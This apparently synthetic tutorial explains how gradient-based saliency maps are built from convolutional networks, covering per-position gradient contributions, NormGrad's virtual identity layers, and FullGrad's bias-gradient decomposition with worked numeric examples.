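# Combining gradient-based attribution maps across layers and channels into one saliency map

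## What a convolutional network provides for a saliency map

A saliency map, usually a heatmap laid over a photograph, shows how much each part of the photograph mattered to an image classifier's output. If a network labels a photograph "tiger cat", the map might be bright over the striped flank and dark over the sofa. Many methods build these maps from gradients, which measure how much the network's output changes when the image or the network's internal values change slightly. Researchers developed most of these methods for convolutional networks, which produce thousands of internal maps for a single photograph. The methods differ mainly in how they combine those internal maps into one.

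### Filters, channels and layers

A convolutional network processes an image in layers. Each layer takes in a stack of number grids and puts out another stack; the first receives three grids, the red, green and blue values of the pixels. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, describe the basic operation. A small block of weights, called a filter or kernel, slides across the input. At each location the network multiplies every weight by the input value beneath it and adds up the products. The filter spans all the input grids at once, so a 3×3 filter in a layer that receives 64 grids has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights. The network then adds one more number, the filter's bias, which is the same at every location. For filter $k$ at position $u$ the result is

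$$z_k(u) = b_k + \sum_c \sum_d w_{k,c}(d)\, x_c(u+d),$$

where $x_c$ is the $c$-th input grid, $d$ runs over the nine cells of the filter, and $b_k$ is the bias.

A filter uses the same weights at every location, so it produces a grid of outputs. This grid is called a channel (many papers say "feature map"), and a layer with 64 filters has 64 channels. Most networks then apply a ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result, $a_k(u) = \max(0, z_k(u))$, is the activation of filter $k$ at position $u$. A unit is one filter at one position.

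Stride and pooling make the grids smaller from layer to layer. The stride is the number of cells the filter moves between one location and the next. Pooling slides a window across a channel and keeps only a summary of the values inside it. Max-pooling, for example, keeps the largest value. With input width $i$, window width $k$, stride $s$ and a border of $p$ zeros on each side, the output has width $\lfloor (i + 2p - k)/s \rfloor + 1$.

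The standard example is VGG-16, which Simonyan and Zisserman trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs for *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014). Its 3×3 filters have stride 1 and a one-cell border of zeros, so a 224×224 grid stays 224×224. Its 2×2 max-pooling has stride 2 and reduces the grid to 112×112.

The region of the image that can influence a unit is the unit's receptive field. Two stacked 3×3 layers cover 5×5 pixels and three cover 7×7, and after each pooling step every further layer adds twice as much as before. For a simple chain of $L$ layers, Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the width

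$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1) \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i .$$

For VGG-16, the theoretical receptive field is 196 pixels wide at the last convolutional layer and 212 after the final pooling. Their figure for ResNet-50, a deeper network from 2015 that appears in many of the experiments, is 483 pixels, more than twice the width of the usual input. A bright cell in a deep map can therefore reflect pixels far from the spot it covers. However, *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) showed that a pixel's influence follows a Gaussian curve that peaks at the centre and fills only a fraction of the theoretical field. This makes it reasonable, though not exact, to lay a 14×14 map over a photograph.

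### The class score and its gradients

After its convolutional layers, VGG-16 has three fully connected layers, in which each unit takes every value from the previous layer as input. These units have no position in the image, so they provide no maps. The last layer has 1,000 outputs, one for each class. Each output is a class score, or logit, written $f$ for the class under study. A softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Saliency methods commonly start from the score rather than the probability, because a probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave this reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, where they used gradients to generate images typical of a class.

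The gradient of the class score $f$ with respect to an activation is the rate at which $f$ changes as that activation changes and the rest of its layer stays fixed. If an activation is 2.0 and its gradient is 0.5, raising the activation to 2.1 would raise the score by about 0.05. A negative gradient means that raising the activation slightly would lower the score. These estimates hold only for small changes, and they may poorly predict the effect of setting the activation to zero.

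Software computes these gradients by backpropagation. A forward pass runs the image through the network and stores the activations. A backward pass then sets the gradient to 1 for the chosen class score and 0 for every other class, and works back towards the image with the chain rule. Simonyan and colleagues describe how each kind of layer passes the gradient back. A convolution applies the same weights to the gradient, with the filter flipped. A ReLU keeps the gradient where the input was positive and sets it to zero elsewhere. Max-pooling sends the gradient only to the position that held the largest value in the window. VGG-16 uses 2×2 pooling windows, so at least three of every four activations just before a pooling layer have a gradient of zero, however strong they are.

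One forward and one backward pass give an activation and a gradient for every unit, for one image and one class. Explaining a second class takes another backward pass but no new forward pass. A method that uses only a late layer can stop the backward pass there. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) say in *Grad-CAM* that this approach is typically an order of magnitude more efficient than methods that cover or crop parts of the image and rerun the network each time.

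### Thousands of maps for one picture

VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers in five blocks, with a pooling step after each block. The sizes below follow from the published design, and each receptive field is for the block's last convolutional layer.

| Block | Layers | Channels per layer | Grid | Channels in block | Activations in block | Receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 64 | 224×224 | 128 | 6.4 million | 5 |
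| 2 | 2 | 128 | 112×112 | 256 | 3.2 million | 14 |
| 3 | 3 | 256 | 56×56 | 768 | 2.4 million | 40 |
| 4 | 3 | 512 | 28×28 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | 92 |
| 5 | 3 | 512 | 14×14 | 1,536 | 0.3 million | 196 |

That makes 4,224 channels and about 13.5 million activations, each with a gradient. The photograph has 50,176 pixels, so a method that uses all of these values has to reduce an average of 270 activations and 270 gradients to one number for each pixel of the saliency map.

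Channels and activations are also distributed very differently across the network. Blocks 4 and 5 hold 73% of the channels but only 11% of the activations, while block 1 holds 3% of the channels and nearly half of the activations. If every channel gets equal weight, the deep layers dominate the saliency map even though nobody chose to favor them.

Using a single layer would avoid some of this, but deep and shallow layers both have drawbacks. Deep layers relate most closely to the class. However, *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) notes that their grids are often only 7×7 or 14×14, and enlarging them blurs fine detail. Shallow layers have the detail, but they capture edges and textures, and standard methods tend to produce noisy maps from them. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) shows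 an example from VGG-16 in which no intermediate layer's map outlined the object well, but the combined map did. One example is weak evidence, but it illustrates the benefit people hope to get from combining layers.

### Attribution maps and saliency maps

An attribution map has positive values where the image gives evidence for the class and negative values where it gives evidence against it. A saliency map has no negative values and shows only how much each position matters. For a photograph of a boxer dog next to a cat, an attribution map for the class "boxer" might be positive on the dog and negative on the cat. A saliency map made from its absolute values would be bright on both animals, while one made by dropping the negative values would be bright only on the dog.

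Published usage is looser than this. In *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define feature attribution as scoring each input value's contribution to the prediction, and they call the resulting heatmap a saliency map whether or not it has signs. They note that the problem has no unique solution, because there is only one prediction but an unknown score for every input value. Many methods narrow the choice by requiring completeness, which means that the class score can be recovered from the attributions, usually by adding them up. Taking absolute values or rescaling generally changes that sum, so a map made for viewing is seldom complete.

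### From input gradients to multi-layer maps

In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues took the gradients at the input pixels and kept, for each pixel, the largest magnitude among the three colour channels. Those maps were detailed, but Selvaraju and colleagues found maps of this kind nearly identical for different classes. Their Grad-CAM (2016) used the last convolutional layer and weighted each channel by its average gradient, which gave coarse maps that did distinguish classes such as cat and dog. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still teaches both methods. FullGrad, which Srinivas and Fleuret introduced in 2019, adds maps from the input and from the biases of all convolutional layers. NormGrad, which Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues introduced in *There and Back Again* (2020), scores each position by the size of its contribution to the gradient of a layer's weights. The same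 paper compared several ways of weighting layers. Much of the work since then has been on merging layers. LayerCAM (2021) took the largest value at each position across layers, and *Age Sensitive Hippocampal Functional Connectivity* (2025), a brain-imaging study, replaced that maximum with a sum so that extreme values from deep layers would not dominate. *Winsor-CAM* (2025) limits extreme importance scores, then uses the scores to weight Grad-CAM maps from all convolutional layers. In *Combi-CAM* (2026), Faget, Lisani and Colom add the maps from 32 blocks of the EfficientNet-B4 network, while Domeniconi and colleagues multiply maps from different depths. *Mutually Exclusive Multiclass Lesion Segmentation in Neuroimaging* (2026) trains a small extra network to set the weights for each class and position.

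### The steps from gradients to one picture

Different as they look, these methods make the same few decisions.

1. Extract a value for each position of each channel. It may be the gradient alone, the product of gradient and activation (gradient × activation), or the gradient at the filter's output times the filter's bias (the bias-gradient).
2. Merge the channels of a layer, so that the 512 values at one position become a single value. A sum, a weighted sum, a maximum or a norm will do this.
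3. Treat the signs: keep them, take absolute values, or set negative values to zero.
4. Rescale the values to a common range. Min-max rescaling subtracts the map's minimum and divides by its range, so that the values run from 0 to 1.
5. Resize the map to the image, for instance from 14×14 to 224×224, by interpolating between neighbouring cells.
6. Merge the layers by adding, multiplying or taking the maximum, with or without weights.

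Post-processing usually means everything done to a map after the gradients are computed, including taking absolute values, rescaling, clipping, smoothing and resizing.

Some methods use a different order, which changes the result. Grad-CAM sums the weighted channels, then sets negative values to zero. FullGrad takes the absolute value of each channel's map, rescales it and resizes it before summing. If two channels have values of +3 and −3 at the same position, a plain sum gives 0, while taking absolute values first gives 6.

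### How researchers test the result

For ordinary photographs nobody knows the correct map, so the evidence for one choice over another comes from indirect tests.

- In the pointing game, the evaluator finds the highest point of the map and counts a hit if it falls on the object in question, or within 15 pixels of it in the version that Rebuffi and colleagues used.
- Pixel removal means blacking out a set share of the pixels, either the most or the least salient, and measuring how far the network's output for the class changes.
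- For remove-and-retrain, the evaluator deletes the most salient pixels from every image in a dataset, trains a new network on what is left and records the loss of accuracy.
- Insertion restores pixels to a blurred or otherwise uninformative image in order of salience, deletion takes them out of the original in the same order, and the result of each is the area under the curve of the class probability.
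- Intersection over union (IoU) compares the part of the map above some threshold with a mask of the object, dividing the area they share by the area they cover together.
- The correlation between maps for two classes, such as the most and the least probable, measures class sensitivity, which is how much a map changes when a different class is explained.
- Randomisation replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, often layer by layer, to check that the map changes too.

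## Getting a map of positions from shared filter weights

A filter uses the same weights and bias at every position in the image, so the gradient of each weight or bias is a sum with one term per position. Training uses only the total, to update each weight and bias once for the whole image. A saliency method can instead keep the separate terms, which form a map of positions.

Suppose a channel has only four positions, which share one bias, and the gradients of the class score at the filter's output are 3, 0, 0 and 2, in order. Raising the bias slightly raises the output at every position by the same amount, so the score rises 3 + 0 + 0 + 2 = 5 times as fast as the bias. Training uses only this sum, so gradients of 1, 1, 1 and 2 would lead to the same change in the bias. The map keeps the four separate gradients, which show that the effect comes from the first and last positions.

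Positive and negative effects can also cancel in the total. If the gradients at four positions are 3, 0, 0 and −3, they sum to zero and a training step would not change the bias, even though two of the positions matter a good deal. Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers*, give this as a reason for splitting up such sums in language models that run one block of layers several times. Large and opposite effects in early and late passes can add up to nearly zero.

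### The contribution of each position

As before, $z_k(u)$ is the output of filter $k$ at position $u$, before the ReLU. The gradient of the class score $f$ with respect to that output is $g_k(u)$. A shared parameter affects the score through every position, so by the chain rule its gradient is the sum, over positions, of $g_k(u)$ times the rate at which $z_k(u)$ changes with the parameter.

For a bias that rate is 1, because the network simply adds $b_k$ to each output:

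$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial b_k} = \sum_u g_k(u).$$

A scaling layer multiplies each channel by one number, $z_k(u) = \alpha_k x_k(u)$. Many networks have such a layer inside batch normalisation, a step that standardises each channel and then rescales and shifts it. Here the rate is the input value itself:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial \alpha_k} = \sum_u g_k(u)\, x_k(u).$$

For a convolution, the weight $w_{k,c}(d)$ multiplies the value of input channel $c$ at offset $d$ from the current position, so

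$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_{k,c}(d)} = \sum_u g_k(u)\, x_c(u+d).$$

The term for one position is that position's spatial contribution. The column $\mathbf{g}_u$ holds the gradients at position $u$, one for each output channel, and the column $\mathbf{x}_u$ holds the input values there. For a convolution, $\mathbf{x}_u$ is replaced by the unfolded patch $\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_u$, a column of every input value that the filter covers at $u$. The contribution for all the filters of a layer is then the outer product $\mathbf{g}_u \tilde{\mathbf{x}}_u^{\top}$, a matrix that holds every product of one gradient and one input value.

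| Shared parameter | Contribution at position $u$ | Size with $K$ channels in, $K'$ out | Size with 512 channels in and out, 3×3 filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | $\mathbf{g}_u$ | $K'$ | 512 |
| Scaling | $\mathbf{g}_u \odot \mathbf{x}_u$ (channel by channel) | $K'$, which equals $K$ | 512 |
| $N \times N$ convolution | $\mathbf{g}_u \tilde{\mathbf{x}}_u^{\top}$ | $K' \times N^2K$ | 512 × 4,608, or 2.4 million |

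The last column matches the final convolutional layer of VGG-16, which has 196 positions. Writing out all of the convolution's contributions there would take about 460 million numbers for one image. But two vectors with 5,120 values in total determine the matrix at each position, so it is enough to save the gradients and activations during the usual forward and backward passes. Kaissis and colleagues do this with hooks, small functions that record both quantities before the software sums their products.

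A small example shows how much the kind of parameter matters. The four positions have input values of 1, 4, 2 and 5, and the gradients are the same as before. The convolution is a one-dimensional filter three cells wide, with zeros beyond the border.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input value | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | |
| Gradient at the output | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | |
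| Contribution to a bias | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Contribution to a scaling factor | 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| Contribution to the three filter weights | (0, 3, 12) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (4, 10, 0) | (4, 13, 12) |

Position 1 ranks first for the bias, and position 4 ranks first for the scaling factor. The filter gives three numbers at each position, so making a map still requires choosing how to reduce them to one.

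All of this is exact, and the formula is older than its use in saliency maps. Grosse and Martens (2016) wrote down the sum for convolutions in *A Kronecker-factored approximate Fisher matrix for convolution layers*, as a routine step towards a faster training method. The same sum appears in language models, which reuse their weights for every token (a word or piece of a word). *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) showed that the gradient of a weight matrix in these models is a sum of one outer product per token. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) applies the idea to models that read text and images together. It keeps a separate value for each word and image patch of a training example, whereas the usual measure of the example's influence adds them up.

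In a convolution, the values in a channel can be compared across the image because they all refer to the same weight. Grosse's *CSC321 Lecture 11* contrasts convolution with locally connected layers, in which each unit also takes in a small region but every location has its own weights. Such a layer would also give a gradient for each location, but each gradient would belong to a different weight, so a bright cell next to a dark one might only mean that the two weights have different functions.

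### Extract, then aggregate

In 2020, Rebuffi and colleagues developed a general two-phase method based on keeping the terms of the sum separate. The extraction phase computes each position's contribution at a chosen layer with shared parameters. The aggregation phase reduces the vector or matrix at each position to a single number, for instance with a sum, a maximum or a norm.

Several methods that had looked unrelated are instances of this recipe. The input gradients of Simonyan and colleagues are contributions to a bias, reduced by taking the largest magnitude. Gradient × activation is a contribution to a scaling factor, summed over channels. NormGrad takes the norm of a contribution to a convolution. The recipe covers only methods that leave backpropagation unchanged. It excludes guided backpropagation, for example, which changes how the gradient passes through a ReLU.

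Grad-CAM fits this framework only when each channel's gradient is the same at every position, because it averages the gradient over positions before building the map. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 meets this condition because it feeds into average pooling, which reduces each channel to its mean and so gives every position in the channel the same gradient. At this layer, Grad-CAM is each position's contribution to a scaling factor, summed over channels, with negative values dropped.

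Rebuffi and colleagues derive all this from the training loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The algebra is the same for the class score, but the maps can differ. Katz and colleagues give the gradient of this loss with respect to the output scores as $p - 1$ for the correct output and $p$ for every other output, where $p$ is that output's probability. If a network correctly gives "tiger cat" a probability of 0.9, the loss gradient at any earlier point is −0.1 times the gradient of the tiger-cat score, plus the gradients of the other 999 scores with weights that add up to 0.1. A map made from the loss therefore mixes in evidence about other classes. Its signs are also reversed, since evidence for the class lowers the loss, and its values shrink as the probability of the correct class approaches 1. Starting from $f$ avoids these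 complications.

### The virtual identity layer

The method requires shared parameters, but a researcher may want a map at a point that has none, such as the output of a ReLU or pooling layer. For real convolutions, the contributions combine gradients at the layer's output with activations at its input, which may have different numbers of channels. The first convolution in block 4 of VGG-16, for example, has 256 input channels and 512 output channels, so its gradients and activations cannot be multiplied channel by channel.

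The solution of Rebuffi and colleagues is to imagine an extra layer that copies its input. It can be

- a bias layer in which every bias is 0,
- a scaling layer in which every factor is 1, or
- a convolution whose $k$-th filter has a 1 at its centre for channel $k$ and 0 everywhere else.

With any of these choices, the output equals the input and the gradient passes back unchanged, so the network computes exactly what it did before. The imaginary parameters still have gradients, which measure how the score would change if a factor rose slightly above 1. Each of these is again a sum over positions, with terms $g_k(u)\,x_k(u)$, but the gradient $g_k(u)$ and the activation $x_k(u)$ are now taken at the same point of the network. The program can compute these terms without building the layer, by recording both quantities at the chosen point and multiplying them.

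Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2019) first presented the idea in *NormGrad*, a short earlier version of the work that used only the 1×1 convolution. They point out that Grad-CAM implicitly relies on the same trick, since it also multiplies activations and gradients from one point.

The convolutional identity layer is harder to interpret than the scaling layer. With 512 channels, a 1×1 identity convolution has 262,144 weights, of which 512 are ones and the rest are zeros. The contributions to the ones are the same products that a scaling layer would give. The contributions to the zeros pair the gradient of one channel with the activation of another, so they describe connections the layer does not have. A norm over the whole matrix counts both kinds of contribution equally.

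To check the substitution, Rebuffi and colleagues made NormGrad maps for 50,000 ImageNet validation images, once from real convolutions and once from identity convolutions placed after them. They computed the rank correlation between the two maps for each image. The average correlation was between 98.4% and 99.5% at the four ResNet-50 layers they tested. In VGG-16 it was between 97.8% and 99.2% at the last layer of each of the first four blocks, and 94.3% at the last convolutional layer. Their main text gives "over 95%" for every layer, which is slightly too high for VGG-16's last convolutional layer. Pointing game accuracy differed between the two kinds of map by 0.53 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.62.

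These figures are reassuring, but the two maps agree partly because they share a factor, the size of the gradient column. Each map multiplies it by the size of an activation column, which holds the input patch for the real convolution and the output values for the identity convolution. Comparing only the activation factors would be a stricter test. The check also covers only convolutions reduced by a norm. Biases don't need it, because their real and virtual contributions are both just the gradient.

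Özer and Öksüz (2021) provide independent evidence in *Explainable Image Quality Analysis of Chest X-Rays*. They trained a ResNet-34 to detect foreign objects such as buttons and clips, then placed virtual identity layers after its last convolutional block. They scored the maps on test X-rays with marked objects, using the pointing game with a 25-pixel tolerance. The maps scored 0.854 with a scaling layer, 0.856 with a 1×1 convolution and 0.862 with a 3×3 convolution, but only 0.112 with a bias layer.

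That collapse follows from the formulas. ResNet-34 ends in average pooling, so the gradient is the same at every position of the last block. A bias contribution consists only of the gradient, so a bias map taken just before average pooling is always flat and cannot locate anything. Scaling and convolution also use the activations, which vary by position, and the choice between these two hardly mattered here. When Özer and Öksüz combined bias maps from four depths of the network, the score rose to 0.766 because the gradient is not uniform at earlier layers.

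### An effect on training is not a share of the score

A spatial contribution measures how one position in one image would change a parameter in the next training step. This can differ widely from the amount that the position added to the class score.

In the four-position example, let the three filter weights be 0.5, 1.2 and −0.25, with a bias of 0. The filter's output is 1.2 × 1 − 0.25 × 4 = 0.2 at position 1 and 0.5 × 2 + 1.2 × 5 = 7 at position 4. Multiplying these by the gradients, 3 and 2, gives 0.6 and 14, so by this measure position 4 matters over twenty times as much as position 1. In a ReLU network, these products are parts of the score. It follows from the work of Srinivas and Fleuret that summing them over a whole layer and adding terms for the later biases gives the exact score.

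The contributions to the weights were (0, 3, 12) and (4, 10, 0). Their lengths, the square roots of the summed squares, are 12.4 and 10.8, so NormGrad would rank position 1 first. The large input next to position 1 is multiplied by a negative weight, and the result nearly cancels the rest of the output, which keeps the position's share of the score small. But because that input is large, changing the weight would have a strong effect. Similarly, the bias is 0 and adds nothing to the score anywhere, but the contributions to it are still 3, 0, 0 and 2.

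The 2019 paper, subtitled *Finding the Pixels that Matter for Training*, contrasts that aim with explaining the model's output. In its VGG-16 example, a photograph of a cat and a dog with "tiger cat" as the target, the basic NormGrad map highlighted both animals because both would change the weights. The map is the same whether the goal is to raise or lower the loss. The 2020 paper presents the same quantity as a saliency map and evaluates it mostly by how well it locates objects. Good results on that test support using the map in practice, but it still measures each position's effect on training rather than its share of the score.

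An experiment in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) shows how far the answers to the two questions can differ. Bacha and George trained a ResNet-18 to tell sheep from cows and put a red square in the corner of the training images that showed sheep. The network came to rely on the square and often classified sheep without one as cows. For one such mistake, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep in the test image, which didn't explain the mistake because the cause was a square that the image lacked. Bacha and George then took the gradient of a score that compares the weight gradients of the test image and the most influential training image. The resulting map of the training image highlighted the square.

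They also tested directly whether maps of this kind predict the effect of training, using a small network and CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photos. For 1,000 pairs of a training and a test image, they kept only some of the training image's pixels, took one extra training step on them, and measured the loss on the test image. The loss fell by 0.078 on average with the top 20% of pixels and rose by 0.083 with a random 20%. The advantage shrank as they kept more pixels and was no longer statistically clear at 70%. However, their maps use pixel gradients rather than spatial contributions, so interpreting NormGrad as a map of training effects relies on the algebra rather than on this experiment. The algebra describes only a single small step from the finished weights, not which images or regions shaped those weights.

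Locations in the map also need caution, because a filter three cells wide reads neighbouring cells too. In the example, most of position 1's contribution of 12 comes from the input value at position 2. The 2019 version of NormGrad dealt with this by crediting a patch's value to every cell in the patch, whereas the 2020 version assigns it to the central position. Each value in a filter's bias-gradient map also depends on the image outside the filter's window, because the gradient at the filter's output depends on which later units are active. Srinivas and Fleuret describe these values as depending only on inputs within the window, which is true of the filter's output but not of the gradient.

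In a deep layer, a position's contribution belongs to its whole receptive field, and the derivation gives no way to divide it among the pixels in that field.

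## Choosing what to map: gradients, activations or biases

Every spatial contribution contains a gradient. A method can map that gradient alone, or multiply it by the activation or by the filter's bias. A network with one hidden unit shows how much the results can differ. The hidden unit multiplies an input of 3 by 2 and adds a bias of −1, which gives 5. The ReLU leaves 5 unchanged. The output layer multiplies it by 1.5 and adds a bias of 0.5, so the class score is 8.

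| Quantity | Formula | Value at the hidden unit | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $g_k(u)$ | 1.5 | How fast the score changes with the filter's output |
| Gradient × activation | $g_k(u)\,a_k(u)$ | 7.5 | The part of the score that passes through the unit |
| Bias-gradient | $g_k(u)\,b_k$ | −1.5 | The part of the score that comes from the unit's own bias |

The gradient measures sensitivity, which can be zero even when the score is high, an effect called saturation. Srinivas and Fleuret discuss the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays there. At $x = 2$ the score is 1, but the gradient and the gradient times the input are both zero.

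*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced a remedy called integrated gradients. The user picks a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input, then multiplies by the difference between the two:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

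These attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. In the saturation example, a baseline of 0 gives $x$ the whole score of 1. Srinivas and Fleuret object that the result depends on the baseline. They would assign the score to the bias, which is the constant 1 at the front of the formula.

Tests on input pixels have given conflicting results on whether multiplying the gradient by the input helps. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) used four measures that hide pixels in order of importance and track the network's output. On an AlexNet without biases, gradient × input beat the plain gradient on three of them. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (Grabska-Barwińska, 2020) found that on VGG-16, gradient × input did worse than the absolute gradient summed over the colour channels.

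Inside the network, a channel's bias-gradient map is its gradient map multiplied by a constant, whereas the gradient × activation map also depends on how strongly the filter responded at each position.

### The full-gradient decomposition

The case for mapping biases depends on an exact formula for the class score, which is easiest to derive for a ReLU network without biases.

Multiply such a network's input by a positive number $k$. A convolution without a bias multiplies its output by $k$ too. So does a ReLU, because $\max(0, kz) = k\max(0, z)$, and so do average pooling and max-pooling. The whole network therefore satisfies $f(kx) = k f(x)$, a property called positive homogeneity. Differentiating both sides with respect to $k$ gives $\nabla f(kx)\cdot x = f(x)$, and setting $k = 1$ gives

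$$f(x) = \nabla f(x) \cdot x .$$

The products of each pixel's gradient and input add up exactly to the score. Hesse and colleagues show that this also holds for leaky ReLUs, which shrink negative values instead of removing them, and networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it to a later layer.

Biases break the argument, because they stay the same when the image gets brighter. Srinivas and Fleuret restore it by treating each bias as a weight on an extra input $v_i$ that always equals 1. The network then computes $b_i v_i$ wherever it used to add $b_i$. Multiplying the image and all the extra inputs by $k$ multiplies the score by $k$, so the earlier result applies to the enlarged input:

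$$f = \nabla_x f \cdot x + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial v_i}\, v_i .$$

Since $v_i$ enters the network only through $b_i v_i$, its derivative at $v_i = 1$ is $b_i\,\partial f/\partial b_i$. This gives the full-gradient decomposition:

$$f(x) = \nabla_x f \cdot x + \sum_i b_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_i}.$$

For a convolutional filter, the bias term splits by position into a map of bias-gradients, $b_k\,g_k(u)$. In the one-unit network, the gradient at the input is 1.5 × 2 = 3, so the input contributes 3 × 3 = 9. The hidden bias contributes −1.5 and the output bias contributes 0.5. The three terms add up to the score, 8, which is smaller than the input term alone.

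Multiplying out the network is another way to see the result. For a given image, each ReLU either passes its input on or replaces it with zero, so the network reduces to sums and products of known numbers. *Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation* (2021) multiplies out a network with three hidden layers and gets one term for the input and one for each layer's biases. Each bias passes only through the weights of later layers.

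The derivation needs a gradient, but a ReLU has none when its input is exactly zero. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) shows that the sum is still exact in that case if the software sets that unit's slope to zero.

### Biases that are not listed as parameters

Many networks contain constants that act as biases without carrying the name. Batch normalisation is the main source. In a trained network it uses a stored mean $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$ for each channel, together with a learned scale $\gamma_k$ and shift $\beta_k$:

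$$\gamma_k \frac{z - \mu_k}{\sqrt{\sigma_k^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta_k \;=\; \frac{\gamma_k}{\sqrt{\sigma_k^2 + \epsilon}}\, z \;+\; \left(\beta_k - \frac{\gamma_k\,\mu_k}{\sqrt{\sigma_k^2 + \epsilon}}\right).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The bracket on the right is the implicit bias. With a scale of 2, a mean of 3, a standard deviation of 1.5 and a shift of 1, it is 1 − 4 = −3. A program that counts only the shift would record +1, which has the wrong sign. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that implicit biases are often much larger than explicit ones. The formula requires the network to be in evaluation mode, because in training mode the mean and variance depend on the images being processed.

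Smooth activation functions leave a different kind of remainder, an implicit bias. Srinivas and Fleuret replace the function $s(z)$ by its tangent line, $s(z) = s'(z)\,z + b_s$, and treat $b_s$ as this bias. For a ReLU, $b_s$ is zero. SiLU multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1 that grows with the input. In *LibraGrad*, Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) calculate its implicit bias at $z = 1$. The output is 0.731 and slope times input is 0.928, so the implicit bias is −0.197.

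That number changes with the image and the position, so it is not a shared parameter like a convolution's bias. Srinivas and Fleuret count anything the input gradient does not account for as an implicit bias, so the sum is exact for any network, but only by definition.

In some layers, such as the layer normalisation common in transformers, an implicit bias would have to account for almost all of the output. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of its input values and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling the input therefore barely changes the output, and Mehri and colleagues prove that gradient times input is close to zero. Instead of relying on an implicit bias, they treat the standard deviation as a constant during the backward pass, which makes the decomposition exact again.

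Armenta uses another rule for activation functions, replacing the slope $s'(z)$ with the ratio $s(z)/z$ so that the remainder disappears whenever $z$ is not zero. For SiLU at $z = 1$, the backward pass uses 0.731 instead of 0.928. For a ReLU the slope and the ratio are equal, but for smooth functions the resulting values are no longer gradients.

### From the exact sum to the FullGrad map

FullGrad turns the decomposition into a picture by adding post-processed maps:

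$$S(x) = \psi(\nabla_x f \odot x) + \sum_{l} \sum_{k \in l} \psi(b_k\, g_k),$$

where $l$ runs over the convolutional layers, $k$ over the channels of each layer, and $\odot$ multiplies two grids cell by cell. The function $\psi$ does the post-processing:

$$\psi(m) = \mathrm{upsample}\left(\frac{|m| - \min|m|}{\max|m| - \min|m|}\right).$$

It takes absolute values, applies min-max rescaling, and then enlarges the map by bilinear interpolation, which fills each new cell with a weighted average of its neighbours.

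The decomposition is exact for the signed products before $\psi$ is applied, provided the sum includes every bias. FullGrad leaves out the biases of the fully connected layers, so its map is incomplete even before post-processing. In VGG-16, the convolutional layers have 4,224 biases, and the fully connected layers have another 8,193 that can affect a given class score (4,096 in each of two hidden layers and one for the class itself).

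Each step of $\psi$ then changes the total. Taking absolute values makes evidence against the class positive. Rescaling gives a channel that contributed 0.01 to the score the same range as one that contributed 5. Enlarging a 14×14 map to 224×224 spreads each cell over about 256 pixels, which multiplies the sum by about 256 unless the program divides by the same factor. Srinivas and Fleuret call the map approximate for these reasons. Wang and colleagues also identify the missing fully connected biases and the enlargement as gaps between the theory and the implementation.

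Rescaling has a further consequence for the biases themselves. Within a channel, $|b_k\,g_k(u)| = |b_k|\,|g_k(u)|$. Both the numerator and the denominator of the rescaling formula contain the factor $|b_k|$, so it cancels:

$$\psi(b_k\, g_k) = \psi(g_k) \quad \text{whenever } b_k \neq 0 .$$

Under the published formula, FullGrad's channel maps are rescaled gradient maps. A filter with a bias of −3 and one with a bias of 0.001 produce the same map if their gradients are the same. Biases affect the saliency map only by shaping the gradients, except that a bias of exactly zero removes its channel. This fits Srinivas and Fleuret's reason for merging the maps this way, which is to let each filter independently indicate which positions matter. It also means that good results for FullGrad are weak evidence that the sizes of the biases matter.

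### Why a single map cannot keep everything

Srinivas and Fleuret also prove that no method can avoid a loss when it reduces a network to one map. A ReLU network divides the space of possible images into regions. Throughout a region the same units are active, so the score is a linear function, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, with its own $w$ and $b$ for each region. There are two properties that a map might reasonably have:

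- Weak dependence means that the map stays the same throughout a region and depends only on that region's $w$ and $b$.
- Completeness here means that a fixed rule recovers $f(x)$ from the map and the image together. This is looser than requiring the map to add up to the score.

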